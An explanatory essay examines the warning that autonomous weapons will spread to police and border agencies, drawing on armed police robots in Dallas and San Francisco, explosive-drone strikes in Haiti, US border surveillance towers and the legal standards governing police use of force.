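# The spread of autonomous weapons technology into policing and border control

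## What the warning claims and the rules it rests on

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, uses its sensors to pick out a target and applies force to it without anyone approving that particular strike. Armed forces already use such weapons, mainly against missiles, radars and warships. Since 2013, campaigners have warned that police forces and border agencies will acquire the technology too and use it on people. The main campaigners are Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes the other two. They want a treaty to govern these weapons wherever a state uses force, on city streets as well as in war.

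Public debate on the subject tends to mix together police purchases of surplus army equipment, police use of remotely controlled drones and robots, and weapons that fire by themselves, which police may one day own. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about another, so the terms need some care.

### Autonomy, remote control and function creep

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it applies force when a sensor reading (heat, movement, shape, weight or a radar echo) matches a stored "target profile". The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly whom or what the weapon will strike, or when.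 Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. States have provisionally accepted similar wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). This is the working draft of an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed the subject since 2014.

A drone that flies itself to a street corner but fires only when an officer tells it to is a remote-controlled weapon. So are the robots that San Francisco's police asked for permission to arm and the explosive drones flown in Haiti. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve is decision support, and a surveillance tower that classifies people near a border has no weapon. *Shaking the Foundations* (Human Rights Watch, 2014) describes a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone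 that was close to being an autonomous weapon. It could identify people and shoot them, but needed a human order to fire. If it could fire without that order, the same hardware would be an autonomous weapon.

It is harder to tell whether a weapon is autonomous when a person chooses a group and the machine does the rest. According to a United Nations transcript of the expert talks, the answer depends on who selected the target. The people planning an attack have made the selection if they identified a particular formation themselves, but the system is autonomous if they named only a category and the system determines which members to engage. In policing, a system directed at a man the sergeant has pointed out would not be autonomous, while one directed at anyone past the fence with a long object would be.

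Function creep is the widening of a technology's use beyond the purpose it was introduced or approved for. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defined it more tightly, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". He had databases in mind, but the word "imperceptibly" is useful for weapons too. If a council votes openly to arm a robot, it widens the robot's use, but the change is not imperceptible. Koops also observed that the phrase is pejorative and is used to demand a debate. Calling something creep does not show that the next step will follow. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that critics are wrong to treat creep as an exception, because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. That seems most plausible for software,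 where a new use may need no new hardware.

For any particular case, then, it helps to ask:

- Did the technology come from the military?
- Has its use widened beyond what the responsible authority approved?
- Does the machine itself select the person and apply the force?

A case can score on origin and on widening use and still involve no autonomous weapon.

### From a possibility to a prediction

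When Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Shaking the Foundations*, nearly all the debate about autonomous weapons concerned the battlefield. They warned that if the weapons were developed, police could adapt them for crime-fighting and riot control, and governments could turn them on their opponents. In the same month, Amnesty International (2014) told the UN Human Rights Council that it supported a ban both in and outside armed conflict, and that the ban should include robots with less-lethal weapons, which are designed to incapacitate people without killing them, such as tear gas or Tasers.

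Amnesty supplied some evidence a year later. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), it wrote that weapons developed for war would "very likely spill over" into law enforcement. It quoted Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who said that states at first used aeroplanes and drones in war only for surveillance, but armed them once doing so offered an advantage. Amnesty also listed seven products on the market, including the ShadowHawk, an American drone able to carry a shotgun or a grenade launcher. According to a 2011 news report that Amnesty cited, the ShadowHawk had flown against suspected terrorists in Afghanistan and East Africa before a Texas sheriff's office unveiled one, initially for surveillance. The drone had a military origin and its police role could have widened, but a person would still have decided whom to shoot.

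Amnesty conceded this for the whole list, but predicted that full autonomy was "only a matter of time". The list supports the claim that manufacturers offer armed robots to police, but provides little evidence about whether police will let the robots pick targets. However, in the accompanying press release, *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*, Amnesty mentioned less-lethal devices that fire automatically when touched. Under the ICRC's definition, these would arguably be autonomous already, as a landmine is.

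In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch wrote that it was "already apparent" that the weapons would be used in law enforcement, which it had earlier described only as a possibility. In 2014 its legal case rested on the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The 2025 report added peaceful assembly, privacy and non-discrimination.

Put as premises, the argument runs:

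1. The technology will reach police and border forces.
2. In their hands it would break rules on force that are stricter than the rules of war.
3. Existing law will not prevent this.

Therefore a new treaty should cover all use of force, and not armed conflict alone.

The last two premises are in some tension. If human rights law already forbids what the machine would do, it is not obvious why states need another treaty to forbid it. The campaigners answer partly by pointing to the limits of the CCW as a forum. It does not apply to riots and other disturbances short of armed conflict, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) lists human rights among the issues that have received less attention there. The campaigners also question enforcement, because a rule against unlawful killing works largely by punishing whoever killed, and they doubt that there would be anyone to punish.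 The third premise therefore depends on the accountability argument more than its place in the list suggests.

### What a soldier may do and a police officer may not

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies only in war. Human rights law applies at all times, and its standards for police appear mainly in two UN documents, a 1979 code of conduct and the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Neither is a treaty. The ICRC classes them as soft law in *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations*, but notes that human rights bodies widely use them to decide whether a use of force was arbitrary. According to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, lawyers widely regard many of the two documents' key norms as binding. The police standards apply to anyone doing law enforcement, including soldiers who keep order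 in an occupied town.

*The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), a report on an ICRC expert meeting, compares the two regimes. The words necessity and proportionality appear in both, but with different meanings.

In war, the law presumes that attacking an enemy fighter is necessary, so a soldier need not show that the fighter was dangerous at that moment. The experts debated how far this presumption extends, using the example of an isolated fighter who is asleep. The law makes no such presumption for police. Under the rule of last resort, they may use force only when other means have failed or hold no promise of working, and they may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

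Proportionality in war protects bystanders. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but the life of the fighter under attack does not enter the calculation. A police officer, by contrast, must weigh the danger a person poses against the harm that force would do to that person. Police therefore may not shoot dead a fleeing thief who threatens nobody, even if they have no other way to stop the escape. The duty of precaution is also stricter for police, who must plan to avoid using force at all, while soldiers must take care to spare civilians.

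Suppose that a person steps out of a doorway at night holding something long and dark.

A soldier in combat has to establish who the person is, and the object is only evidence of that. The soldier may fire at an enemy fighter, whatever the object turns out to be, but may not fire at a civilian unless that civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment.

Before shooting, a police officer has to establish what the person is about to do. Even someone with a real rifle may be carrying it home or bringing it out to surrender it. The officer must look for an imminent threat of death or serious injury. She must also identify herself and give a clear warning with time to obey, unless that would unduly put her or other people at risk. She must try less extreme means if they could work. If she does shoot, she must limit the damage, get medical help to the person quickly and report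 what happened.

If a machine with a camera and a gun made this decision, its software might classify the object as a rifle and attach a probability. That would partly solve the soldier's problem but help only a little with the officer's. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2025 that a system could also misclassify the object, for example by mistaking a shiny metal cane held close to the body for a gun. It also described a test of an AI model that would have used force on someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because the model predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. Training on more data only increased the model's confidence in its error. People may also behave unusually in front of an armed machine. They may not know what they are supposed to do, or may show fear that the system classifies as a threat, and a deaf person may not hear its order.

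### Could a machine judge better than an officer?

The obvious objection is that these are faults of particular systems and that engineers will fix them. Proponents such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose case Human Rights Watch summarised in 2014, add that a robot would not act out of fear or anger. The objection has force because some of the campaigners' technical claims are dated. In 2014 Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine "intelligent" enough to talk someone down, and in 2025 it repeated the doubt in milder words. Conversational systems now talk fluently with people every day, though it is still doubtful whether a desperate person would listen to one that was pointing a gun. Likewise, the error rates that Human Rights Watch quoted for commercial face-analysis software come from a 2018 study. The products misjudged the gender of light-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent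 of the time, but two of the three misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more than 34 per cent of the time. These figures show how unevenly errors can fall, but not how a present-day model would perform.

Better recognition may still not be good enough, because most people whom police cameras record are harmless. Suppose one passer-by in 10,000 poses an imminent threat, and a machine detects every such person while wrongly flagging only one harmless person in 1,000. Among a million passers-by, it would flag 100 real threats and about 1,000 harmless people, so roughly ten of every eleven alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, and a force that sent the machine only to emergency calls would get a much better ratio. But they show why a weapon that monitors a street or border all day could be disastrous even with accuracy that sounds superhuman. For the same reason, a fair comparison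 with human officers would have to use the same encounters for both.

Human police also kill unlawfully, sometimes out of panic or prejudice. Human Rights Watch acknowledges this but replies that people can respect the rights of others, and do so every day, and that they can understand and face the consequences when they do not. That is true, but it would be a weak reason to prefer human police if machines killed fewer innocent people. Human Rights Watch also argues that people have an innate resistance to killing. This argument rests partly on S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops in the Second World War usually fired at the enemy, a figure that historians have long disputed.

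A better reply is that people can refuse orders. Human Rights Watch argued in 2014 that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who tells them to fire on their own people, and that a ruler with autonomous weapons need not fear this. The United Nations principles protect such refusals by forbidding punishment of an officer who declines an unlawful order to use force. Making the machines more capable would not remove this problem, and making them more obedient would worsen it.

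The most interesting objection is that a machine can wait before firing because it has no life to lose. Much police shooting is lawful only because the officer is in danger. If no officer is present, self-defence is no longer a ground for firing, and the main excuse for skipping the warning is gone too. In principle, then, a robot should face a stricter standard than a human officer and could meet it more easily. But when the person threatens a hostage or a passer-by, waiting is as dangerous as ever, and it helps only if someone uses the time to negotiate. The bigger difficulty is that a remote-controlled robot offers the same advantage, since its operator is also out of danger and can wait. The objection is therefore a decent argument for keeping officers at a distance, but it gives little reason to let the machine decide whether to fire.

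### Objections that better technology would not remove

A good enough machine would resolve most of the worries about perception, but Human Rights Watch's argument from dignity is meant to apply even to a weapon that never made an error. The organization argues that respect for a person's worth depends on how a killing comes about as well as on whether it was justified. On this view, even an error-free weapon would wrong its target, because nothing in the process could grasp the value of the life it ended. Its developers would have reduced the person to data points long before the encounter.

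The strength of the dignity argument depends on what one thinks dignity requires. An officer who shoots in half a second of terror also deliberates little over the value of a life, and Heyns himself spoke of preserving a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". People who care mainly about not dying by mistake might reasonably prefer the more accurate weapon, but accuracy would not persuade those who think the state owes each person a human decision before it kills. The argument also applies equally to soldiers, so it supports a general ban on using autonomous weapons against people and adds little to the claim that policing has stricter rules.

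Autonomous weapons could also make it hard to hold anyone accountable for unlawful force. Police superiors answer for such force if they knew or should have known of it and failed to act. That test is hard to apply to an operator who could not foresee what a weapon would do, and nobody can punish the weapon. Heyns (2017) stressed that a robot's "autonomy" is not comparable to the human autonomy usually thought necessary for moral responsibility. Suing the manufacturer may also fail, because defence contractors in the United States generally escape liability for the harm their products cause.

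Part of this problem is technical. Human Rights Watch puts much of the blame on opaque software, and if engineers could build a weapon whose behaviour its operator reliably understood, the operator would have less excuse. A legislature could also make the police agency liable for whatever its weapon did, foreseeable or not, so that families could claim compensation. Prosecuting anyone for a killing would still be hard unless someone had meant it or ignored a known risk, because no officer would have decided to shoot the person killed.

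## Armed robots and drones in police hands

Police and their contractors have already used robots and drones to kill people with explosives. Dallas police did so once, in 2016, and a Haitian government task force has killed more than a thousand people this way since March 2025. These cases are strong evidence for the campaigners' first premise when it is applied to remote-controlled weapons, but much weaker evidence when it is applied to autonomous ones, because none of the weapons used chose its own target.

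### Dallas

During a standoff with a sniper in 2016, Dallas police put explosives on a wheeled bomb-squad robot, sent it to the gunman and detonated the charge, killing him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes this as the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot. In late 2022 the ACLU of South Dakota, a civil liberties group, called it the only such killing in the country.

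Armies and police both use bomb-disposal robots, so we can learn little from the machine's origin. Officers did put it to a new use, delivering explosives instead of removing them, but they chose the target and set off the charge themselves.

The improvisation matters more than the hardware because any police force with a bomb-squad robot and some explosives could do the same, without buying anything that might prompt questions from the city council.

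### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco's police acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017 but had no policy on using them for force until a state law required one. California's Assembly Bill 481 requires police to list their military-style equipment, including drones, robots and tear gas, and to have elected officials approve a policy for its use. According to the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigned against the police proposal, the first draft did not say how officers could use the robots. The committee argues in the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* that this omission left police the option of using them for force.

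A later draft permitted deadly force when a risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option. It also allowed officers to use robots in arrests and when executing warrants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the draft before the vote, warning that police tend to start using equipment meant for extreme circumstances in everyday work.

San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the San Francisco Police Department said it had no plans to fit robots with guns. A robot might carry an explosive charge to breach a building with a violent or armed person inside, or to incapacitate or disorient that person, and only three senior officers could authorise this. The department classed such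 a charge as an intermediate level of force, or as a higher level if it caused serious injury or death. This classification is odd because the officer who sends in the charge does not yet know which level will apply.

The police chief, William Scott, called robots a last resort for an age of mass violence. If the alternative is for officers to storm a room, a robot may save their lives, and perhaps a hostage's. The Friends committee replied that robots let officers kill impersonally and at a distance, which makes them more likely to use lethal force. San Francisco police were 9.7 times more likely to kill Black people than white people between 2013 and 2021, and the committee expected robots to widen that disparity. The police had cited the Las Vegas mass shooting, but the committee said questioning had made clear that a lethal robot would not have been safe or effective there.

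One killing with a robot in Dallas is not enough evidence to show whether distance makes police more willing to kill. Much depends on what they would have done without the robot. If they could have waited outside and negotiated, the robot makes it easier to stop waiting and does little to save officers' lives.

The supervisors had to vote twice for the policy to become law. On 5 December the three who had opposed it joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall, and the next day the board reversed itself. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), reported a unanimous vote to ban lethal robots for the time being, while the Friends committee reported an 8–3 vote in which five supervisors switched sides. The two reports probably describe different votes. Five switches would turn the original 8–3 approval into an 8–3 ban,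 and the Associated Press also said the unanimous vote was on the whole equipment policy, which by then included the ban.

The board sent the question of lethal robots back to a committee, so the board could still allow them later. In June 2026, EFF still cited San Francisco as the first city to ban police from using deadly force through robots. Police in nearby Oakland had wanted to arm robots with shotguns. Fortune reported that they dropped the plan after public opposition and chose pepper spray instead.

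The episode suggests that armed police robots are not inevitable, but the outcome depended heavily on publicity. The Friends committee found that elected officials elsewhere in California rarely challenged police proposals unless residents organised against them.

### Drones and the firms that sell them

San Francisco's police have since started using drones. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, write that the department began flying them regularly two years earlier and has since expanded their use beyond its written policy, escaping local and state oversight. Although their complaint is about surveillance rather than weapons, this change fits Koops's definition of function creep better than the robot vote did, because it happened gradually and without an open decision.

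By July 2026, hundreds of other departments had cleared a necessary hurdle to starting "drone as first responder" programmes, which send a drone to an emergency call, often ahead of officers (Lipton, 2026, *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*). If Heyns was right that states tend to arm surveillance aircraft once they see an advantage in doing so, one would expect it to happen with these fleets.

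Manufacturers are currently one of the main obstacles to arming police drones. Skydio, an American company that supplies entire fleets for these programmes, had given the impression that it would stop armed forces from putting weapons on its drones. In 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that "I've gotten some things wrong" in this area, and that it was misguided for a technology company to ban such uses. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, takes this as a signal that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do. Bry was answering a question about the military, so his remarks are only indirect evidence about police sales. Guariglia makes a stronger, broader point that where a company's own policy is the only barrier, the company can remove it at any time.

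Axon, a large police technology company, paused work on a Taser-armed drone after a national backlash. It had been developing the drone as a response to school shootings. A newer company, Campus Guardian Angel, has since taken up the idea. It planned pilot programmes in schools in Georgia and Florida for the autumn of 2026, using drones designed to swarm around an attacker, crash into them and shoot irritants at them.

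A person shooting at schoolchildren is about the clearest case for police use of force, so the police standards are a weak argument against these drones. EFF's practical objections are stronger. The demonstrations online mostly show drones hitting stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and a real attacker might fire at the drone and hit people fleeing behind it. EFF also worries that school drones would make armed drones seem a normal answer to other policing problems, which is plausible but harder to test.

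Police can already buy some of the parts of an autonomous weapon. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a survey of the field, describes machines with cameras, sensors and facial recognition that can do varying amounts of their work without a person. Combining those parts with a weapon may not be technically difficult. But these machines, like the products Amnesty listed in 2015, are weak evidence that police intend to let machines choose whom to harm.

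### What American law restricts

Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, wrote in November that many Americans were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. The claim that no laws protect them is somewhat overstated. Assembly Bill 481 requires Californian police to seek public approval, and San Francisco adopted its own ban. In 2018 Congress also prohibited flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. But these are a disclosure rule, a city policy and an aviation rule that allows exceptions, and they fall well short of a national ban on arming police drones.

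In June 2026 EFF asked lawmakers to go further than San Francisco had. It wants cities and states to stop buying weaponised drones and robots. It also wants rules against using either to cause any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers or deliberate collisions. San Francisco's ban covered deadly force by robots, so it presumably would not have stopped police from using a robot with pepper spray, like the one Oakland's police settled on.

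Legislators have proposed several narrower or broader measures:

- A New York City bill of 2021 would have barred the city's police from using or threatening to use armed robots. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other places.
- A New York State bill would ban civilians from weaponising robots, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.
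- A similar Massachusetts bill had exceptions for defence contractors and police bomb squads. It would also require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency, as the ACLU of Massachusetts explains.
- A Montana bill would apply to everyone, including local police.

The robot that killed the Dallas gunman belonged to a bomb squad. The Massachusetts exception could therefore permit a similar killing if it covers everything a bomb squad does, rather than only bomb disposal.

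The proposed restrictions on police depend on whether a machine is armed or causes harm, regardless of whether a person or software selects the target. This makes them broader than a ban on autonomous weapons. They are probably also easier to enforce, because an inspector can more easily see a shotgun on a robot than establish what its software would do.

### Haiti's explosive drones

Haiti is the most serious case. Gangs control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and violence killed more than 8,000 people in the country in 2025. In March of that year, a task force created by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé began attacking gang members with small four-rotor drones carrying explosives. Vectus Global, a private military company led by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, supports the operations. According to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*, the company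 was contracted to supply drones and "experienced fighters", and the US State Department licensed the work.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members, according to its March 2026 release, which Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) quotes. Caribbeanet Roundup reported 57 operations from November to 21 January, up from 29 in the previous three months.

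Organisations operating in Haiti reported the attacks behind these figures, according to Human Rights Watch's *map showing number of armed drone operations per commune in Haiti* (2026). Human Rights Watch also interviewed doctors, relatives of victims and community leaders, according to a Reuters story in Chronicle.lu (2026). It analysed seven videos and geolocated four of them, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. The UN human rights office gives the same totals for people with no gang ties, 60 killed and 49 injured, over nearly the same period, although it includes helicopter attacks and divides the dead differently between adults and children. The two counts therefore probably share much of their data, so the UN count adds less confirmation than it seems to.

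Casualties from individual strikes are harder to establish. In September 2025 drones hit a gathering that a gang had organised in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood. The UN human rights office reported that the blasts killed four children playing in a nearby street. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, put the toll at 15 civilians, eight of them children.

Later figures suggest that drones have harmed fewer bystanders. The UN's office in Haiti (BINUH) counted 69 people from the general population among the victims of drone strikes in the first quarter of 2026. The commentary in Small Wars Journal attributes all 69 to a strike on one gang leader's home, but the UN text it quotes gives 69 as the total for the whole quarter. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports that explosive drones killed or injured nine people without gang ties, six of them children, from April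 to June. Total casualties from security operations roughly halved over the same period, so the task force may simply have flown fewer missions.

#### Who flies the drones, and who picks the targets

It is not entirely clear that this is policing. Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) describes the task force as a mixture of Haitian police officers and members of the foreign company. A police spokesman said the police use drones for surveillance and referred questions about armed drones to the government, according to Canada-Haiti Information Project's *Haiti turns to weaponized drones in fight against gangs*. That separation seems doubtful, because an explosive drone accidentally went off at a police SWAT base in August 2025 and killed two officers, as Chronicle.lu noted. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International called on the authorities to clarify who operates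 the drones and under what legal framework.

There is less doubt that people, rather than software, chose the drones' targets. Operators control the drones remotely using live video, Caribbeanet Roundup reported. In February 2026 a spokeswoman for the UN human rights office said that some or even most of the strikes could be described as targeted killings, because they appeared to be aimed at people identified in advance, according to UNOG's *Haiti UN Human Rights report*.

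Haiti's experience does support the warning about military methods. A private military company brought a battlefield technique into a campaign against criminals, and within a year the government had made it one of its main tools. Canada had foreseen something like this. Before giving Haiti drones, it made the Haitian government promise not to use them to kill people, The San Juan Daily Star reported.

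#### The government's defence

Fritz Alphonse Jean, then chair of Haiti's transitional presidential council, argued that the strikes were needed to defeat the gangs. Canada-Haiti Information Project's *As Haiti turns to lethal drones to fight gangs* reports that Jean told the Financial Times the population "has had it up to here". An unnamed official called collateral damage inevitable and "just a detail".

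The desperation is understandable, and the drones have had some effect. The Global Initiative found that they forced gang leaders to keep moving and limited daytime attacks. But by March 2026 they had not led to the death or arrest of any major gang leader. Leaders had dug shelters, fortified buildings and surrounded themselves with civilians. In Inter-American Dialogue's *What's Behind the Use of Drones in Haiti's Conflict?*, Henry Ziemer, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the drones as a stopgap. This record weakens the claim that the strikes are necessary, although nobody can say how much more territory the gangs would have taken without them.

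#### Police rules or the law of war?

Whether most of the strikes were lawful depends on which body of law applies. They would be hard to justify under police standards, even if all of the roughly 1,180 other dead really were gang members, but many could be lawful attacks on enemy fighters under the law of war.

Fighting between a state and an armed group counts as an armed conflict when the violence is intense enough and the group is organised enough. The Lieber Institute's *Haiti’s Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold* (2026), by five legal scholars, argues that the fight with Viv Ansanm, Haiti's main gang coalition, meets both conditions, citing its hierarchy of commanders, coordinated attacks and control of 85 to 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince. It does not extend the conclusion to every gang in the country. Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office apply police standards,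 and the Security Council resolution that created an international force against the gangs mentions only human rights law.

The scholars make a strong case on the facts, and they are right that an unwelcome result is no reason to reject it. But the result is very unwelcome, because by some estimates up to half of Viv Ansanm's members are children, and the law of war would allow attacks on children while they take a direct part in hostilities, even if they were forced to fight.

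They also count the government's own drone strikes as evidence that the violence is intense enough, and they say that the use of military-grade weapons indicates a shift in how the government itself sees the situation. A state that brings such weapons into policing can thus help create the conditions under which looser rules apply. This complicates the campaigners' second premise, that police who acquire military technology will remain bound by the stricter rules.

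Both bodies of law require the authorities to investigate apparently unlawful killings. The UN human rights office found that, as of February 2026, Haiti's judicial authorities did not appear to have opened any investigation into the drone and helicopter operations. Campaigners fear that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to hold responsible. The operations in Haiti involve operators, commanders and a contractor who could be questioned, but the courts have not yet questioned them.

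## Drones and surveillance towers at borders

Software at US borders finds people on its own but controls no weapons, whereas in Haiti people chose the targets and used drones to kill them. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol, runs more than 800 surveillance towers. Many of them can pick out a person crossing the desert without anyone steering the camera.

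Campaigners usually mention borders together with policing. Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots*, for instance, names border control as another possible setting for autonomous weapons. TRT World's *How 'killer robots' can alter the warfare and border control* (2021), relaying Amnesty's version of the warning, gives the example of killer robots monitoring refugees. But monitoring needs no weapon, and surveillance towers already do it, so the warning depends on a further step from watching people to using force on them.

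### How a tower works

Construction Dive summarises CBP's own account of an autonomous surveillance tower, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A radar scans the surroundings and detects movement.
2. The tower turns its camera towards the movement.
3. Software analyses the image and classifies what it shows, for example as a person, a vehicle or an animal.
4. If the software finds something of interest, it alerts a Border Patrol agent.
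5. The agent decides what the object really is and whether it poses a threat.

The tower is "autonomous" in the first four steps. A person decides only at the fifth, and sees only what the software has flagged, so the human check can catch false alarms but does much less about people the software misses. Border Patrol agents and officials have described algorithms that mistook groups of people for cattle. In those cases the software presumably sent no alert, so agents had nothing to decide.

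To turn this chain into an autonomous weapons system, someone would have to add a weapon, a mechanism to aim it at whatever the tower is tracking, and an instruction to fire without waiting for the agent. If the agent still decided when to fire, the result would be a remote-controlled weapon. The tower would not need to identify individuals, since a target profile can be as crude as "person".

According to The Marshall Project (2026), the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, distinguishes systems that only detect movement from those that use biometrics to identify or track individuals, and it does not class the towers as a "rights-impacting" use of AI. This distinction may be a sensible way to sort privacy risks, but it would be a poor guide to the risks of force, because a weapon can kill someone it has not identified.

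### How many towers, and where the next ones will go

The *DHS Annual Assessment* by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the current number of towers as 803 in some passages and 830 in another. The lower figure looks right, because adding the 1,497 new towers CBP plans gives the 2,300 it expects to have by March 2034. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) estimates that there are about 850 along the northern and southern borders together. The government does not publish the locations, so EFF has mapped them from public records, satellite images and road trips. By January 2026 it had found 585 along the Mexican border.

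Anduril, an American defence technology company, makes the original autonomous towers, and CBP has deployed more than 350 of its standard model. The Israeli company Elbit supplies an older type, the integrated fixed tower, according to *CBP Releases RFP For Consolidated Border Surveillance Tower Program* (2022). General Dynamics has built others. FedScoop reported that its technology division won a $71 million order in June 2026 for towers that can track hundreds of targets at once. CBP is also fitting older towers with new radars and cameras so they can work autonomously, and the law now requires all additional towers to have AI.

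CBP (2026) has budgeted $1.297 billion for towers and $403 million for drones from last year's tax and spending law. The tower money probably won't pay for the whole expansion. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* describes a contract for more than 200 long-range towers, which works out at up to $1.8 million each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost about $2.7 billion. GAO also found that the programme had lacked an approved cost and schedule baseline since 2022, so the figure of 2,300 is best read as a goal.

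CBP officials told GAO that the 1,497 new towers would go to coastal and maritime areas, though most public discussion has been about the desert. Coastal towers could also overlook cities. In April 2026 CBP was seeking permission to put an Anduril tower above San Clemente, a Californian city well north of the border. CBP said the tower would watch for activity offshore, but the site is a ridge a mile and a half inland that overlooks most of the city, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026).

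If CBP began using such a tower to follow people in the streets below, that would be function creep in Koops's strict sense. There is no evidence that CBP intends this, but residents would struggle to find out if it happened. Rosenthal's *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands* (2026) profiles the artist D.A. Gonzales, who photographs the towers and then files freedom of information requests, hoping to learn what the towers' cameras recorded at the time.

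### Which way the technology travels

EFF's *Border Surveillance Technology* argues that the borderlands often serve as a testing ground where military surveillance enters domestic law enforcement before moving to the interior. EFF points to surveillance balloons that began in military use and now fly over American soil. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* quotes a Border Patrol agent in Tucson as saying, "This is the proving ground for all sorts of tech." The Department of Homeland Security announced that it was training four-legged "robot dogs" for the border, though the account published by York University describes machines with cameras and sensors rather than guns.

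The best-documented transfer is of Black Hawk helicopters, which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) acquired from the US Army and now flies. According to the Government Accountability Office, CBP has all the military equipment removed from each helicopter and then has its own instruments and sensors installed. This shows that equipment can pass from soldiers to border police without its weapons, but it doesn't show what CBP would do with an armed drone.

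Drones deserve closer attention than towers because they can approach people. EFF's *Drones and Robots* describes radar that can detect footprints and tyre tracks from the air, and says authorities are experimenting with ways for drones to tell whether someone is carrying a gun. A gun detector is closer to a targeting system than the software towers use to distinguish people from cows, because an officer deciding whether to shoot would want to know whether the person was armed. It would not show whether that person was threatening anyone.

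### Deaths near the towers

On 8 April 2024, José Morales Bernal crossed into New Mexico within range of three Anduril towers. Landfill workers saw him before the Border Patrol did. He later died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation, opens with his case.

The *MIT Technology Review* investigation compared nearly 4,000 sites where human remains were found with the locations of nearly 600 towers. *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that more than 1,050 people died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, and that most did not die in blind spots. More than 110 of them were within range of the newer Anduril towers. A separate analysis of the California border found 138 cases in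 four years and estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half the sites (*Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers*, 2026).

These numbers do not show that the towers caused the deaths. CBP puts towers where people cross, so deaths would probably occur near them even if the towers worked well. Anduril also said that a death near a tower does not mean the tower missed the person, and that CBP operates the towers once it has them. Some of the people who died may have triggered alerts that nobody answered. Agents told the reporters that they were stretched too thin to respond to every alert.

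CBP could settle many cases by checking each death against its tower records, but it has no process for doing so. It usually deletes footage after 30 days unless an internal review is under way, and the reporters' sources said it had never audited deaths near the towers (*MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026)). The reporters consider their own count too low, partly because CBP publishes no full map of the towers. Their records are also incomplete, because they asked sheriffs in 17 Texas counties for files and got usable ones from 14 (*MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026)).

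#### Do the towers push people onto deadlier routes?

Some researchers argue that border surveillance causes deaths by pushing people onto riskier routes. Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in one busy corridor between Sonora and Arizona in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*. They used mapping software to model how terrain and other features affect people's movement, according to GIJN. They found that people had shifted to more dangerous desert routes, with a greater risk of dehydration and heat exposure, Coda Story reported.

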